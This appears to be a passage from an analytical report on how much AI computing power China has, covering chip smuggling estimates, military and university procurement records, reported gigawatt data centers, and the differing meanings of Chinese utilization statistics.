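The figure of 25,000 now looks much too low. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 is more than ten times as high, and the Center for a New American Security estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is right, the Xinjiang plans would have needed about a sixth of all smuggled computing power, so China as a whole could have had enough chips. The officials also doubted that 80,000 chips could be brought to one county. That doubt is harder to dismiss, because the known smuggling cases involve many dealers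 and buyers rather than one central purchaser.

A developer may also name an Nvidia chip to indicate a level of performance. In December 2025, for instance, Beihang University in Beijing advertised for a supplier to rent it "H200-level" computing power. A developer that got a project approved by promising H100s might accept Huawei chips just as readily.

The legal position has also changed since the investigation. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and it later cleared ten companies to buy them. Nvidia had not yet delivered any when Engadget published *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. A developer that planned to use H200s in 2024 could not legally buy them, whereas a similar plan from 2026 might depend on a license.

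### What Yiwu has built since

The main facility in Yiwu is the Tianshan Smart Valley Advanced Computing Cluster, a data center covering 35,000 square meters. It is in a computing zone of about 93 hectares and has a planned capacity of more than 60,000 petaflops. Yu reports that 17 computing companies had moved into the zone by the end of January 2026. They had 7,500 petaflops in use and were connecting another 14,500.

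If these are 16-bit figures, the capacity in use was equivalent to about 7,600 H100s, or 9 percent of the 80,500 that developers had wanted for the compound. Adding the machines that companies were still connecting would bring the total to about 22,000, or 28 percent. The planned 60,000 petaflops is equivalent to about 61,000 H100s, so the plan may have shrunk by a quarter, unless the compound Bloomberg described includes more than this cluster.

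Xinhua, China's state news agency, visited a few months later, and its report supports part of this. *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes hundreds of servers running day and night in one room of the cluster. This is consistent with the 7,500 petaflops, which would take about 950 servers with eight H100s each. Paruq Yehya, a local official, told Xinhua that three clients were competing for one company's servers, but also that machines were "waiting for" people, because equipment had arrived before the staff to run it.

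Neither article identifies the chips in Yiwu. Xinhua reports that Huawei's and other Chinese chips are now in large-scale use across the northwest, but C4ADS (2026), a research organization in Washington, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang government documents on data-center projects from 2024 and 2025. The public evidence shows that Yiwu has a working AI data center, probably of several thousand H100e, but does not show that it has any of the banned chips in the original plans.

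Other Xinjiang projects also planned to combine Nvidia and Chinese chips. In a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, which NDTV published as *Explained* (2025), Reuters found a June 2025 tender from Urumqi Jiangsuan for a 20,000-petaflop center with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 Nvidia gaming cards and 4,500 servers containing Huawei's 910C. The stated total is too low for that hardware. With eight 910Cs per server, the Huawei machines alone would provide about 27,000 petaflops at 16 bits, and the H200s another 8,000. The total may use a different number format, or somebody may have confused chips with servers. A smaller project in Burqin county, announced in October 2024 at 1.86 billion yuan, was to have 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and 100 with H100s or H200s.

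### How the count for one project went wrong

According to RCR Wireless, Bloomberg's report named only one developer, Nyocor, an energy company based in Tianjin. Nyocor planned for 625 H100 servers, including 250 in the first phase. Each server holds eight chips, so the full plan required 5,000 chips, including 2,000 in the first phase, as Tom's Hardware reported.

*China Plans to Deploy 115,000 NVIDIA AI GPUs Across 36 Data Centers*, by AleksandarK on the technology site TechPowerUp, combined the two phases and described an initial phase of 625 servers, "equivalent to roughly 2,000 chips." That would be 3.2 chips per server. An analyst who took 2,000 chips as the project's total would understate the plan by 60 percent, and one who multiplied the 625 servers by eight chips each would overstate the first phase by a factor of 2.5. The 36 data centers in the headline probably come from Bloomberg's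 phrase "some three dozen."

Other outlets made larger mistakes. Stocktwits' *China Eyes Procuring Over 100,000 Nvidia Chips To Power Remote AI Hub* put all 115,000 chips in one compound, overstating that compound's total by about 43 percent. Asia Business Daily claimed in its headline that China had secured the chips, although its article correctly reported that Bloomberg had found no evidence of this. RCR Wireless suggested that the unnamed compound might be a computing center planned for Urumqi, which is hundreds of kilometers from Yiwu. All of these articles are based on the same investigation, so having several of them doesn't strengthen the evidence for the plan.

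FilingReader's *Jin Kai New Energy delivers $10m AI computing contract* (August 2025), an AI-generated summary of company filings, reported that a subsidiary of Nyocor (Jin Kai New Energy in Chinese) had completed the first phase of a contract with a Beijing technology company. The phase was worth 69.12 million yuan for 12 months of computing, storage and related services.

The price suggests that the contract didn't cover the full first phase of 2,000 H100s. Spread over 250 servers, it would come to about 23,000 yuan per server per month, or $0.55 per chip per hour. H100s typically rented for around $2 an hour in 2025, and at that rate the contract would pay for about 550 chips. The chips could also have been cheaper models, and the summary doesn't connect the contract to the Xinjiang site. Still, the disclosure shows that a customer was due to receive computing from the company, which a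 project approval could not show.

### Plans compared with delivery

A few Chinese sources give both planned and operating capacity for the same place, which allows an estimate of how much planned capacity is typically running.

| Place and measure | Operating | Planned or registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiwu computing zone, January 2026 | 7,500 petaflops | more than 60,000 petaflops | under 13% |
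| Tuoli computing park, early 2026 | 12,500 petaflops | 75,000 petaflops | 17% |
| Inner Mongolia, investment, May 2026 | 54.5 billion yuan | 731.1 billion yuan | 7.46% |
| Ulanqab, data-center power | about 1.2 GW in 2025 | 12.5 GW operating or planned, June 2026 | about 10% |

The Inner Mongolian percentage is from Trivium China, and the Ulanqab figures are from Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Ulanqab's 12.5 GW would be more than half of the existing data-center capacity that SemiAnalysis counts in China. Much of it cannot have been running, because the computing industry on the whole western Inner Mongolia grid, which also serves Horinger, drew an average of only 1.1 GW in the first half of 2026.

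These shares are not success rates, because a project approved last year may need more time and officials keep adding new plans to the total. Inner Mongolia is building quickly. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years and reached 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. If ordinary servers still made up about 6 percent of this capacity, AI capacity had grown by nearly a quarter since May. Officials in Tuoli expected companies to complete 30,000 petaflops during 2026, which would be only 40 percent of the registered capacity.

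Some projects fail. Huxiu reported that Nongshang Environment stopped all work at a computing center in Guangzhou in early 2026 because the company had run out of money and shareholders hadn't paid in their capital. No public source tracks a large group of approved projects to the end, so the share that gets built is unknown.

Huxiu reports 458 tenders for AI computing centers in 2024, and more than 500 such centers in use by June 2026, with nearly 400 others planned or under construction. These figures don't show how many of the tenders led to a working center, because a single center can have separate tenders for design, construction, servers and maintenance, while a private company may issue none. The 458 tenders are evidence of a rush to build in 2024, but an analyst would have to match each one to a site before using them to estimate capacity.

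The share of data centers in operation can also look higher when measured by number of sites than by capacity. Just over half of the centers that Strider and SCSP identified were operational, a much higher share than in the table. Finished centers are easier to find than obscure registrations, and a small working center counts as much as a huge planned one. Approvals from the past year or two are better used to identify sites to check than counted toward current capacity.

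### Military and university tenders

Tenders from Chinese public bodies often specify chips by model, so researchers have used them to study who is trying to buy restricted American hardware. The largest of these studies is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), written by John Costello for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Costello examined more than 3,800 procurement records from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and government bodies, dated 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name particular AI chips.

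| Nvidia chip | Procurement records |
|---|---|
| A100 | 177 |
| A800 | 70 |
| H100 | 58 |
| H800 | 17 |

Requests for these chips continued after the United States banned their export to China. The buyers included nearly every branch of the Chinese military, and some said what they wanted the chips for. In January 2024, a military cyber unit sought A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Other buyers wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which would make the purchase look domestic.

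The records include agreements to supply chips but no confirmation of final delivery, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* both note. They are therefore too weak to support Costello's statement to The New York Times that the data show "directly and irrefutably" that American technology equips the Chinese military. In 2022, for example, the Nvidia partner Sitonholy won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply processors to a cyber unit in Guangdong, but the records don't show whether it fulfilled the order.

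Some purchases certainly failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to readvertise several requests for American chips in a different form after the export controls tightened. The number of records is therefore not the number of successful purchases, and more than one record may reflect the same demand.

The records are also a poor guide to quantity. The largest contract WireScreen found was worth 396 million yuan, for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. That is about 835,000 yuan per node. In the Reuters review, a company in Hubei budgeted 307 million yuan for 128 H200 servers, or 2.4 million each. The university's nodes probably had fewer or cheaper chips, and some may have had none. Assuming eight top-end chips per node, or about 3,800 in all, would probably overstate the total.

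Most university purchases are far smaller. Baptista reported for Reuters in March 2026 that four universities, two of them linked to the PLA, had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted chips over the previous year. Harbin Institute of Technology bought eight A100s and Beihang University bought four. Two other universities had advertised for similar servers, but Baptista couldn't tell whether they had found a supplier.

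C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) surveyed contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. One buyer, MIIT's think tank CAICT, awarded a contract for four A100s. C4ADS marks another example, from Shanghai Maritime University, as a tender without a winner. In a later report, C4ADS (2026) warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because they cover only about six months and only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

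Public tenders reveal almost none of the trade in chips smuggled into China, because private technology companies don't have to publish their purchases and some official records conceal the buyer's name. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smugglers brought well over 100,000 chips into the country in half a year of 2025.

Nvidia has used the small numbers of chips in the tenders to argue that its products don't matter to the Chinese military. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than any tender requests, and that China has plenty of domestic chips for military use. The first point is right about training the largest models, but cracking passwords or running a finished model takes far fewer chips. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*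 describes a military laboratory that requested 16 H100s in May 2025 to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. McFaul and Bresnick have reviewed thousands of PLA procurement documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and conclude that the documents can't show the scale on which the military uses American chips.

Renting makes the number of chips even harder to determine. The PLA's logistics force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time. The chips stay in a civilian data center, where other customers may also use them. An analyst who added the military's contract to the data center's purchase would count the same chips twice.

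Unlike tenders, academic papers can prove that chips were used. In November 2025, researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities published a paper describing a model they had trained on four H200s. This shows that at least four working H200s were in China or accessible from there.

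## Press reports, leaks and government allegations

Journalists sometimes report on data centers that don't appear in any public tender or filing. In 2026 they reported two Chinese sites of about one gigawatt each, and a company announced a third of two gigawatts. One gigawatt of Huawei's current chips would provide about six times the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, but there is no good evidence that any of the three sites yet matches Horinger's capacity. The gigawatt figures are planned or design capacities, and many of the people who provide them benefit from making the sites sound large.

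### DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was planning a one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab. People familiar with the project expected part of it to be running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to a summary by Oladimeji (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for the site. The chips would be for inference (running finished models for users) and would fill only part of the planned capacity, according to TechNode (2026).

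Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) notes that neither company confirmed the plan. The best evidence from DeepSeek itself is a set of job advertisements, which support the reported location but not the gigawatt scale. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) describes several senior positions in Ulanqab that paid up to 30,000 yuan a month. One was for an operations and maintenance engineer, according to Huxiu's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026). A company would not normally need such an engineer more than a year before a site opened, so DeepSeek may already own or rent servers in the city. Caixin Global (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies that have built computing infrastructure there.

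The order is also much smaller than the headline size. Epoch AI expects 76,000 of the same chips to need 135 MW in a future building at Horinger, or about 1.8 kW each. At that rate, the order's 160,000 chips would need about 284 MW. They would provide about 78,000 H100e, slightly less than Horinger has now.

Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them. Bloomberg's sources expected memory shortages to limit 2026 production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands of chips for all customers. This fits Epoch AI's production estimate, which leaves at most about 320,000 chips for models other than the 950PR and 910C.

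Several parties could benefit from publicity about the order. Huawei gains a famous customer, and DeepSeek was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. DeepSeek had also asked Chinese officials to press Huawei for faster delivery, so someone at DeepSeek may have hoped a news story would help. But the details about Huawei's shortages are unlikely to have come from Huawei's marketing department, which makes them somewhat more credible.

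A press report gains little support when other outlets repeat it. *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, an entry in the industry database Data Center Map, lists the site as planned, with no exact location and the same opening dates as Bloomberg's report. The entry probably relies on that report, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

### Z.ai's gigawatt data center

On July 20, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which develops the GLM models, had finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and had started running part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* attributes the claim to one unnamed person, who did not disclose the location, cost, construction timeline or chip supplier. Without a location, nobody can check the report against satellite images.

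Z.ai's shares rose 37 percent the next day, after falling more than 40 percent in a week. Chang (2026) writes in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anyone who held the shares had a reason to spread the story, though that doesn't show who did. Chang also cites people familiar with the matter, who described a company acquisition as well as the data center. She may therefore have had her own sources, but they could still be close to the same person.

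A filing from the following month, Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), is better evidence of what the company runs. It reports inference on "a cluster of over 100,000 domestic chips," and its passage on infrastructure does not mention a gigawatt site. Unlike an unnamed source, a listed company risks penalties for misleading investors, but the announcement is unaudited and Z.ai wrote it partly to impress shareholders.

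If the chips are 910Cs or 950DTs, 100,000 of them need 150 to 180 MW. They could all be in the reported data center, where they would use less than a fifth of its capacity, or they could be elsewhere, since the announcement gives no location. Tom's Hardware reports that the site will train GLM models, but Z.ai describes its domestic chips as being mainly for inference.

Z.ai probably could not have paid for a gigawatt of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Z.ai had raised billions of dollars from share sales, and its half-year revenue was about $142 million. Buildings alone cost less, as Jinko Power's $3.6 billion budget for a gigawatt in Ningxia suggests, and Z.ai may be renting them.

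Some details changed as other outlets repeated the story. Bloomberg's source said that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to iFeng's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026). CFi.CN's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) instead reported at least 10,000 chips installed at the gigawatt site. That many chips would use less than 2 percent of the site's power, so someone who read only the second version would conclude that the site was almost empty, which the original report did not claim.

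### Envision's Galaxy Campus

On August 6, 2026, the Chinese green-energy company Envision announced that its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab had begun operating. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) called the campus the world's largest single AI computing facility, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts and support for a million GPUs.

Only the first phase had opened. It is 120 MW, or 6 percent of the planned capacity, and Envision had allocated it to two Chinese technology companies, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)*. W.Media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives the million chips as the figure for the finished campus. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* still lists the project as under construction.

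The design is realistic, since two gigawatts divided among a million chips is two kilowatts each. But Huawei had sold fewer than a million 910Cs by March 2026. At two kilowatts each, the first phase could hold about 60,000 chips, and neither company has said how many it has installed.

Envision's announcement could mislead readers without containing a false statement. It gave the opening of the first phase together with the size of the whole plan, and several headlines combined the two. The company has power equipment to promote and needs tenants for the five gigawatts of such data centers it wants to develop by 2030. Global Times, a state newspaper, presented the story as proof of China's "institutional strengths."

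Outsiders may have seen the first phase of Envision's campus. SemiAnalysis staff toured a campus in Ulanqab in September where the developer had also delivered a first 120 MW. However, SemiAnalysis gave the planned size as 800 MW, so it may not have been Envision's.

### The leaked DeepSeek transcript

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered questions from potential investors for about four hours, and a transcript later circulated online. According to the transcript, Liang put DeepSeek's allocation of Huawei chips at roughly 16,000, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) tests this and other statements from the transcript.

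DeepSeek's reaction suggests that the meeting was real. Bloomberg reported that the company paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. Someone could still have altered or mistranscribed numbers in the leaked account.

The numbers are at least consistent with each other. Four thousand Blackwell chips are about 10,000 H100e, while 16,000 Huawei chips are about 7,800 if they are 950DTs and 12,200 if they are 910Cs. Cunningham calculates that all 20,000 chips together would draw about 23 MW and could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day with DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. He estimates demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion a day. The fleet could therefore plausibly handle DeepSeek's paid traffic, but this doesn't show that the numbers are authentic, because a careful forger could also have chosen plausible ones.

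Liang had reason to be fairly accurate, since he was asking these investors for money and did not expect his remarks to become public. He also had reason to stress how little computing power DeepSeek had, because the money would help pay for more. Even an accurate figure would leave out any Nvidia chips, and some of the "allocated" chips may not have arrived.

Technical details can sometimes narrow down a company's claim. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It did not name them, but said each had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham points out that this rules out the 128-gigabyte 910C and suggests the older 910B or something similar. He estimates the training run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 such chips. If they are 910Bs, Meituan's cluster is equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, less than half of what the same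 number of 910Cs would provide.

### US officials' allegations

US officials have accused at least two Chinese developers of using Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow them to buy. In February 2026, a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government got this information.

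Other evidence is consistent with part of this account. Channel Insider reports that DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia chips for training, and Cunningham finds no evidence that it did the main training of V4 on Huawei chips. But DeepSeek could have used older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally, and a satellite image of the building would not establish which chips it used.

The other allegation concerns Moonshot, which released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused it of copying capabilities from an Anthropic model and obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. Huxiu's article on the accusation includes no supporting evidence or reply from Moonshot. It calls the copying claim ambiguous but describes Chinese developers' use of computing power abroad as an open secret. Moonshot could have rented its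 GB300s in another country, so Kratsios could be right about the chips even if none of them are in China.

Officials may have intelligence that they can't publish, so their claims deserve more weight than a rumor. But they also have policies to defend. An official who wants tighter controls benefits if a strong Chinese model appears to depend on American chips. Former officials can have the opposite incentive. Asia Business Daily relayed a low estimate of banned chips from veterans of the Biden administration, which wrote most of the controls.

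Nvidia also has a commercial interest in arguing for looser controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded the China market to Huawei." He has also called DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web. Both statements support his case for looser controls, as do reports of enormous Huawei orders.

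Neither allegation included a chip count, so neither can improve an estimate of China's total. Adding a guess for each company would also risk counting chips twice, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate already includes an allowance for undetected cases.

### Whether the gigawatt sites contradict the satellite evidence

Cottier and Bye searched China's data-center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, neither of which was an operating gigawatt site. This appears to conflict with the reports about Z.ai and Envision.

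Their comparison, however, uses operating computing capacity, not planned power. Even operating sites with similar power can differ in computing capacity. Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei has almost the same power as Horinger but only 32,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The table converts the claims into the same unit. The ranges for Z.ai and Envision depend on which Huawei chips they have.

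| Site | Headline size | Reported as running or wanted | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | 1 GW | Nothing running; 160,000 chips wanted | 78,000 H100e after delivery |
| Z.ai, location unknown | 1 GW | Over 100,000 chips, possibly elsewhere | 34,000–76,000 H100e |
| Envision, Ulanqab | 2 GW | 120 MW | 33,000–57,000 H100e |
| Huawei, Horinger | 351 MW | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |

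Given these figures, Epoch AI could have examined all three sites and still left them off its list. It would not add DeepSeek's site to its database until construction began.

Bloomberg's source said only that Z.ai had switched on part of its site. A fully running gigawatt site, by contrast, would be a real contradiction. It would need about 665,000 910Cs, almost three-quarters of all that Huawei had sold by the end of March. It would also rival the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists that site at about 1,037 MW in November.

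The claim that Z.ai had *completed* the site is harder to reconcile, because cooling equipment is visible from above whether or not the chips have arrived. A finished gigawatt site would need about 14 buildings like Huawei's at Horinger, all with cooling installed. If Epoch AI had examined such a site, the site should have been the leading candidate in China.

Epoch AI may not have found the site, since nobody has reported its location, although the group considers large sites more likely to attract attention. It may also know the site under a landlord's name. VNET's Ulanqab campus, for example, has less than a third of its projected power running, but Epoch AI lists it as part of a project to build three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036. Someone could easily call a similar project a gigawatt data center years before it reached that capacity.

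The most likely explanation is that Z.ai uses the first part of a site designed for a gigawatt, and that the rest lacks cooling equipment, chips or both. That would fit the company's filing, Huawei's limited production and the satellite search, and would mean that Bloomberg's source was wrong only about how much of the site was finished.

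## Reports of idle and underused data centers

Many Chinese AI data centers are partly empty or little used, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows what share of the country's chips this affects. The best-known figure, that up to 80 percent of new capacity was unused, is vague and dates from early 2025. Newer estimates of the share in use range from about 30 to 71 percent, largely because they measure different things. The highest is the share of racks that contain equipment, while the lower ones are estimates of how much computing customers use.

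### How the 80 percent claim arose

Chinese trade journalists were complaining about idle AI servers by late 2023. Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites an AI Technology Review article that found the industry had overestimated demand and some AI data centers had already closed. A center with 1,250 servers could cost up to 1 billion yuan ($141 million) a year to run, mostly for power and depreciation, so an owner without customers would soon be in financial trouble.

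Shan Zhiguang, a director at the government's State Information Center, gave a similar warning in April 2024, complaining that many localities were building to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand. Che Pan (2024) quoted him in the South China Morning Post that October, along with an HSBC analyst who said that some government-backed data centers sat idle because they were too small or too far from the biggest cities. Shan was partly forecasting, since he said only that building too much too early "may create a glut."

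Che Pan's article also cites a State Information Center figure putting utilization of privately held servers below 5 percent, but that figure covers ordinary processors, not AI chips. Deloitte (2024), in a joint report with Alibaba, put the use of private clouds (computing that organizations keep for themselves) at no more than 5 percent, compared with about 40 percent for public clouds. This is not evidence about AI data centers either, and the comparison suited Alibaba, which sells public cloud services.

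The 80 percent figure became widely known in English in March 2025 through Caiwei Chen's article in MIT Technology Review (2025). She interviewed people in the business, including a project manager, Xiao Li, who knew of two data-center projects that were selling surplus GPUs because investors expected poor returns. At the height of demand, an H100 had cost up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market, but prices had since fallen.

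Chen's interviews support the general picture of a glut, but her figure came from Chinese news outlets, which had reported that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). "Unused" could mean an empty rack, a server that nobody had switched on or a working chip without a customer. Reuters' sources estimated utilization at 20 to 30 percent, but only for some data centers, according to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) on the news site Guancha.

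The 80 percent claim grew broader as others repeated it. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* omitted "up to" in its subtitle and changed "computing resources" to "data center capacity." In 2026, a JPMorgan report cited an estimate that as many as 80 percent of China's data centers might be idle. Guancha objects that the estimate combines AI centers with ordinary web hosting, cloud computing and supercomputers. JPMorgan's figure looks like the original claim without "new," though it may have come from a different source.

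Electricity data make the broad version of the claim very unlikely. If only a fifth of the 24 GW of capacity that SemiAnalysis counts had been running, that fifth would have used about 63 TWh in a year, even at full load and with a PUE of 1.5. The internet data services industry alone used about 78 TWh in 2025, and that category probably leaves out many data centers. The comparison rules out empty buildings on that scale, but not servers that are switched on and mostly idle.

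The original claim covered only new capacity and may have been right at the time. Chen reported that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 projects by 2024 and completed at least 150. They mostly expected to rent out chips for training. Then DeepSeek released its R1 model, which was cheap to train and free to use, and smaller companies gave up on training their own models. Only about a tenth of the more than 140 companies that had registered in 2024 to build large models were still active at the end of the year.

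Both supply and demand have changed a great deal since then. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) gives China's AI capacity as 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up from 788 in June 2025, so about 70 percent of today's official capacity was not yet in the count when Chen's article appeared. *从1000亿到500万亿* (Li 2026) reports figures from a supercomputing conference showing that Chinese users and software now use about 500 trillion AI tokens a day, up from 100 billion in early 2024. The need for chips has not necessarily grown 5,000-fold, because small models need far less computing per token than large ones. But most of these tokens come from running finished models, whereas Chen described a collapse in demand for training.

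### What "utilization" can mean

Guancha distinguishes five measures of utilization. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, uses another measure, the allocation rate.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rack-up rate (上架率) | Racks with equipment installed | Whether the equipment is on |
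| Power-on rate (开机率) | Installed equipment that keeps running | Whether it has any work |
| Allocation rate | Chips assigned to a customer | Whether the customer uses them |
| Chip load | How busy the running chips are | Work lost to delays and faults |
| Effective training throughput | Computing that goes into training a model | Chips used for other work |
| Commercial use | Computing that brings in orders and cash | A company's own use |

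A company that rents out a chip can count it as fully sold even when its computing load is low. Fang Lei, the chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal (2026) that apart from developers of foundation models, most customers rarely use more than 20 percent of their GPU capacity in a single application. He compared them to people who rent a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. Fang's company charges customers for the computing they use instead of the time they reserve, so he has a commercial reason to stress the waste.

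Even a busy chip runs far below its peak speed. For training, CAICT defines model FLOPS utilization as the arithmetic a chip performs for the model divided by its theoretical maximum. CAICT found that 40 to 50 percent is a good result for a cluster, although some operators exceed 50 percent under certain conditions. Chips lose much of the remaining capacity while waiting for data from one another, recovering from faults or saving their progress. Guancha suggests that 1,000 poorly connected chips may do less useful work than 200 in a well-tuned cluster.

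This makes a figure of 30 percent hard to interpret on its own. A cluster that trains models two-thirds of the time at 45 percent of peak speed has an effective utilization of 30 percent. So does one that runs at the same efficiency around the clock but has no chips in a third of its racks, if the analyst divides by designed capacity. On the chip-load measure, 30 percent could mean that most of the chips are idle.

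### A half-empty center in western China

Guancha relays a case from Science and Technology Daily that shows how the measures combine. A center in a western city, on the scale of 1,000 chips, had filled less than 50 percent of its racks. The servers it had installed were less than 30 percent used. If the empty racks were meant for the same kind of servers, the share of designed capacity in use was below:

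0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, or 15 percent

If the figure of 1,000 chips refers to planned capacity, the center had installed fewer than 500, and their use was equivalent to fewer than 150 chips running constantly. The center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate, or at least 23 yuan ($3.40) for each hour a chip was in use. H100s rented for around $2 an hour in 2025, so the center would have lost money even with top-end chips. If all 1,000 chips were already installed, the cost was about 11 yuan ($1.70) per hour of use, and the center would have had to charge nearly as much as an H100 owner to break even.

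The 15 percent figure is useful for judging the investment, but the right figure for discounting a count of installed chips is 30 percent in this case. Multiplying the count by 15 percent would subtract empty racks that it never included.

Huxiu describes a western computing park where less than half the capacity was in use over the year. A new facility there, designed for 100,000 Chinese chips, had filled less than 20 percent of its racks. Huxiu considers this typical of local computing parks, but a new building may have mostly empty racks only because installation has just begun. At Huawei's Horinger campus, one building started operating about a year after its structure was complete.

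Some local centers report much better results. CAICT says an AI center in Ningbo, on the east coast, has had utilization above 80 percent since it opened in January 2023, and one in the small inland city of Lichuan had a "fill rate" above 80 percent after three months. CAICT doesn't define the fill rate. It picked the Lichuan center as a model case, so the center is hardly typical, but it does show that small local centers can find customers.

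### Reconciling the recent figures

| Figure | Published by | Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | MIIT, for June 2026 | Racks filled | All computing facilities |
| About 30% | Inspur, reported in 2026 | Average computing use, undefined | AI data centers |
| 36.8% | CAICT, for 2025 | Chip-hours used, divided by chip-hours supplied | An unspecified group of AI chips |

MIIT's figure is a rack-up rate, as Xinhua's Chinese report *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) states, although Xinhua called it a "utilization rate" in English. The figure shows only that 28.6 percent of racks were empty, and it doesn't separate AI data centers from ordinary ones.

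Inspur's 30 percent figure is closer to what observers want to know, but Guancha and Huxiu both cite it without explaining how the company calculated it. It matters whether Inspur averaged over centers or over chips. China has about 500 AI data centers in use, and CCTV News reports that 52 facilities have more than 10,000 chips each. Hypothetically, 50 large centers could have 20,000 chips each and be 75 percent used, while 450 small ones have 1,000 chips each and are 25 percent used. The average center would then be 30 percent used, but the average chip would be about 60 percent used.

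If Inspur did average over chips, remote western centers can't fully explain the low figure. According to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), western China had only 32.6 percent of the country's AI capacity in June 2026. Even if every chip there were idle, the rest of the country would have to average about 45 percent for the national figure to be 30. Eastern China, with 55.9 percent of the capacity, would need many underused chips too.

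CAICT's figure comes with its own denominator, which makes it possible to check what it covers. Huxiu reports that in 2025 China supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing, of which customers used 1.4 billion. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, so the supply equals:

3.8 billion card-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 434,000 chips running all year

China has far more than 434,000 chips. CAICT itself cites an IDC estimate that companies bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerator cards in 2024 alone. Even if the chips behind the card-hour figure were available for only half of 2025 on average, they would have numbered fewer than 900,000. The computing capacity of 434,000 chips would equal about a fifth of the official total for June 2025 if they were all Huawei 910Bs, or slightly over half if they were all H100s.

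The figure most likely covers computing sold by the hour. A CAICT price survey found that sellers usually charge for pretraining by the server per month and for fine-tuning and inference by the card-hour. A later CAICT report, *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), treats metered computing that customers reach over the internet as a separate market. That market would exclude large companies' own clusters and many long leases. Xie Rendong, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, said at the conference covered by Yicai Global that rented computing makes up about 5 percent of total supply, so a pool of a few hundred thousand chips would be about the right size.

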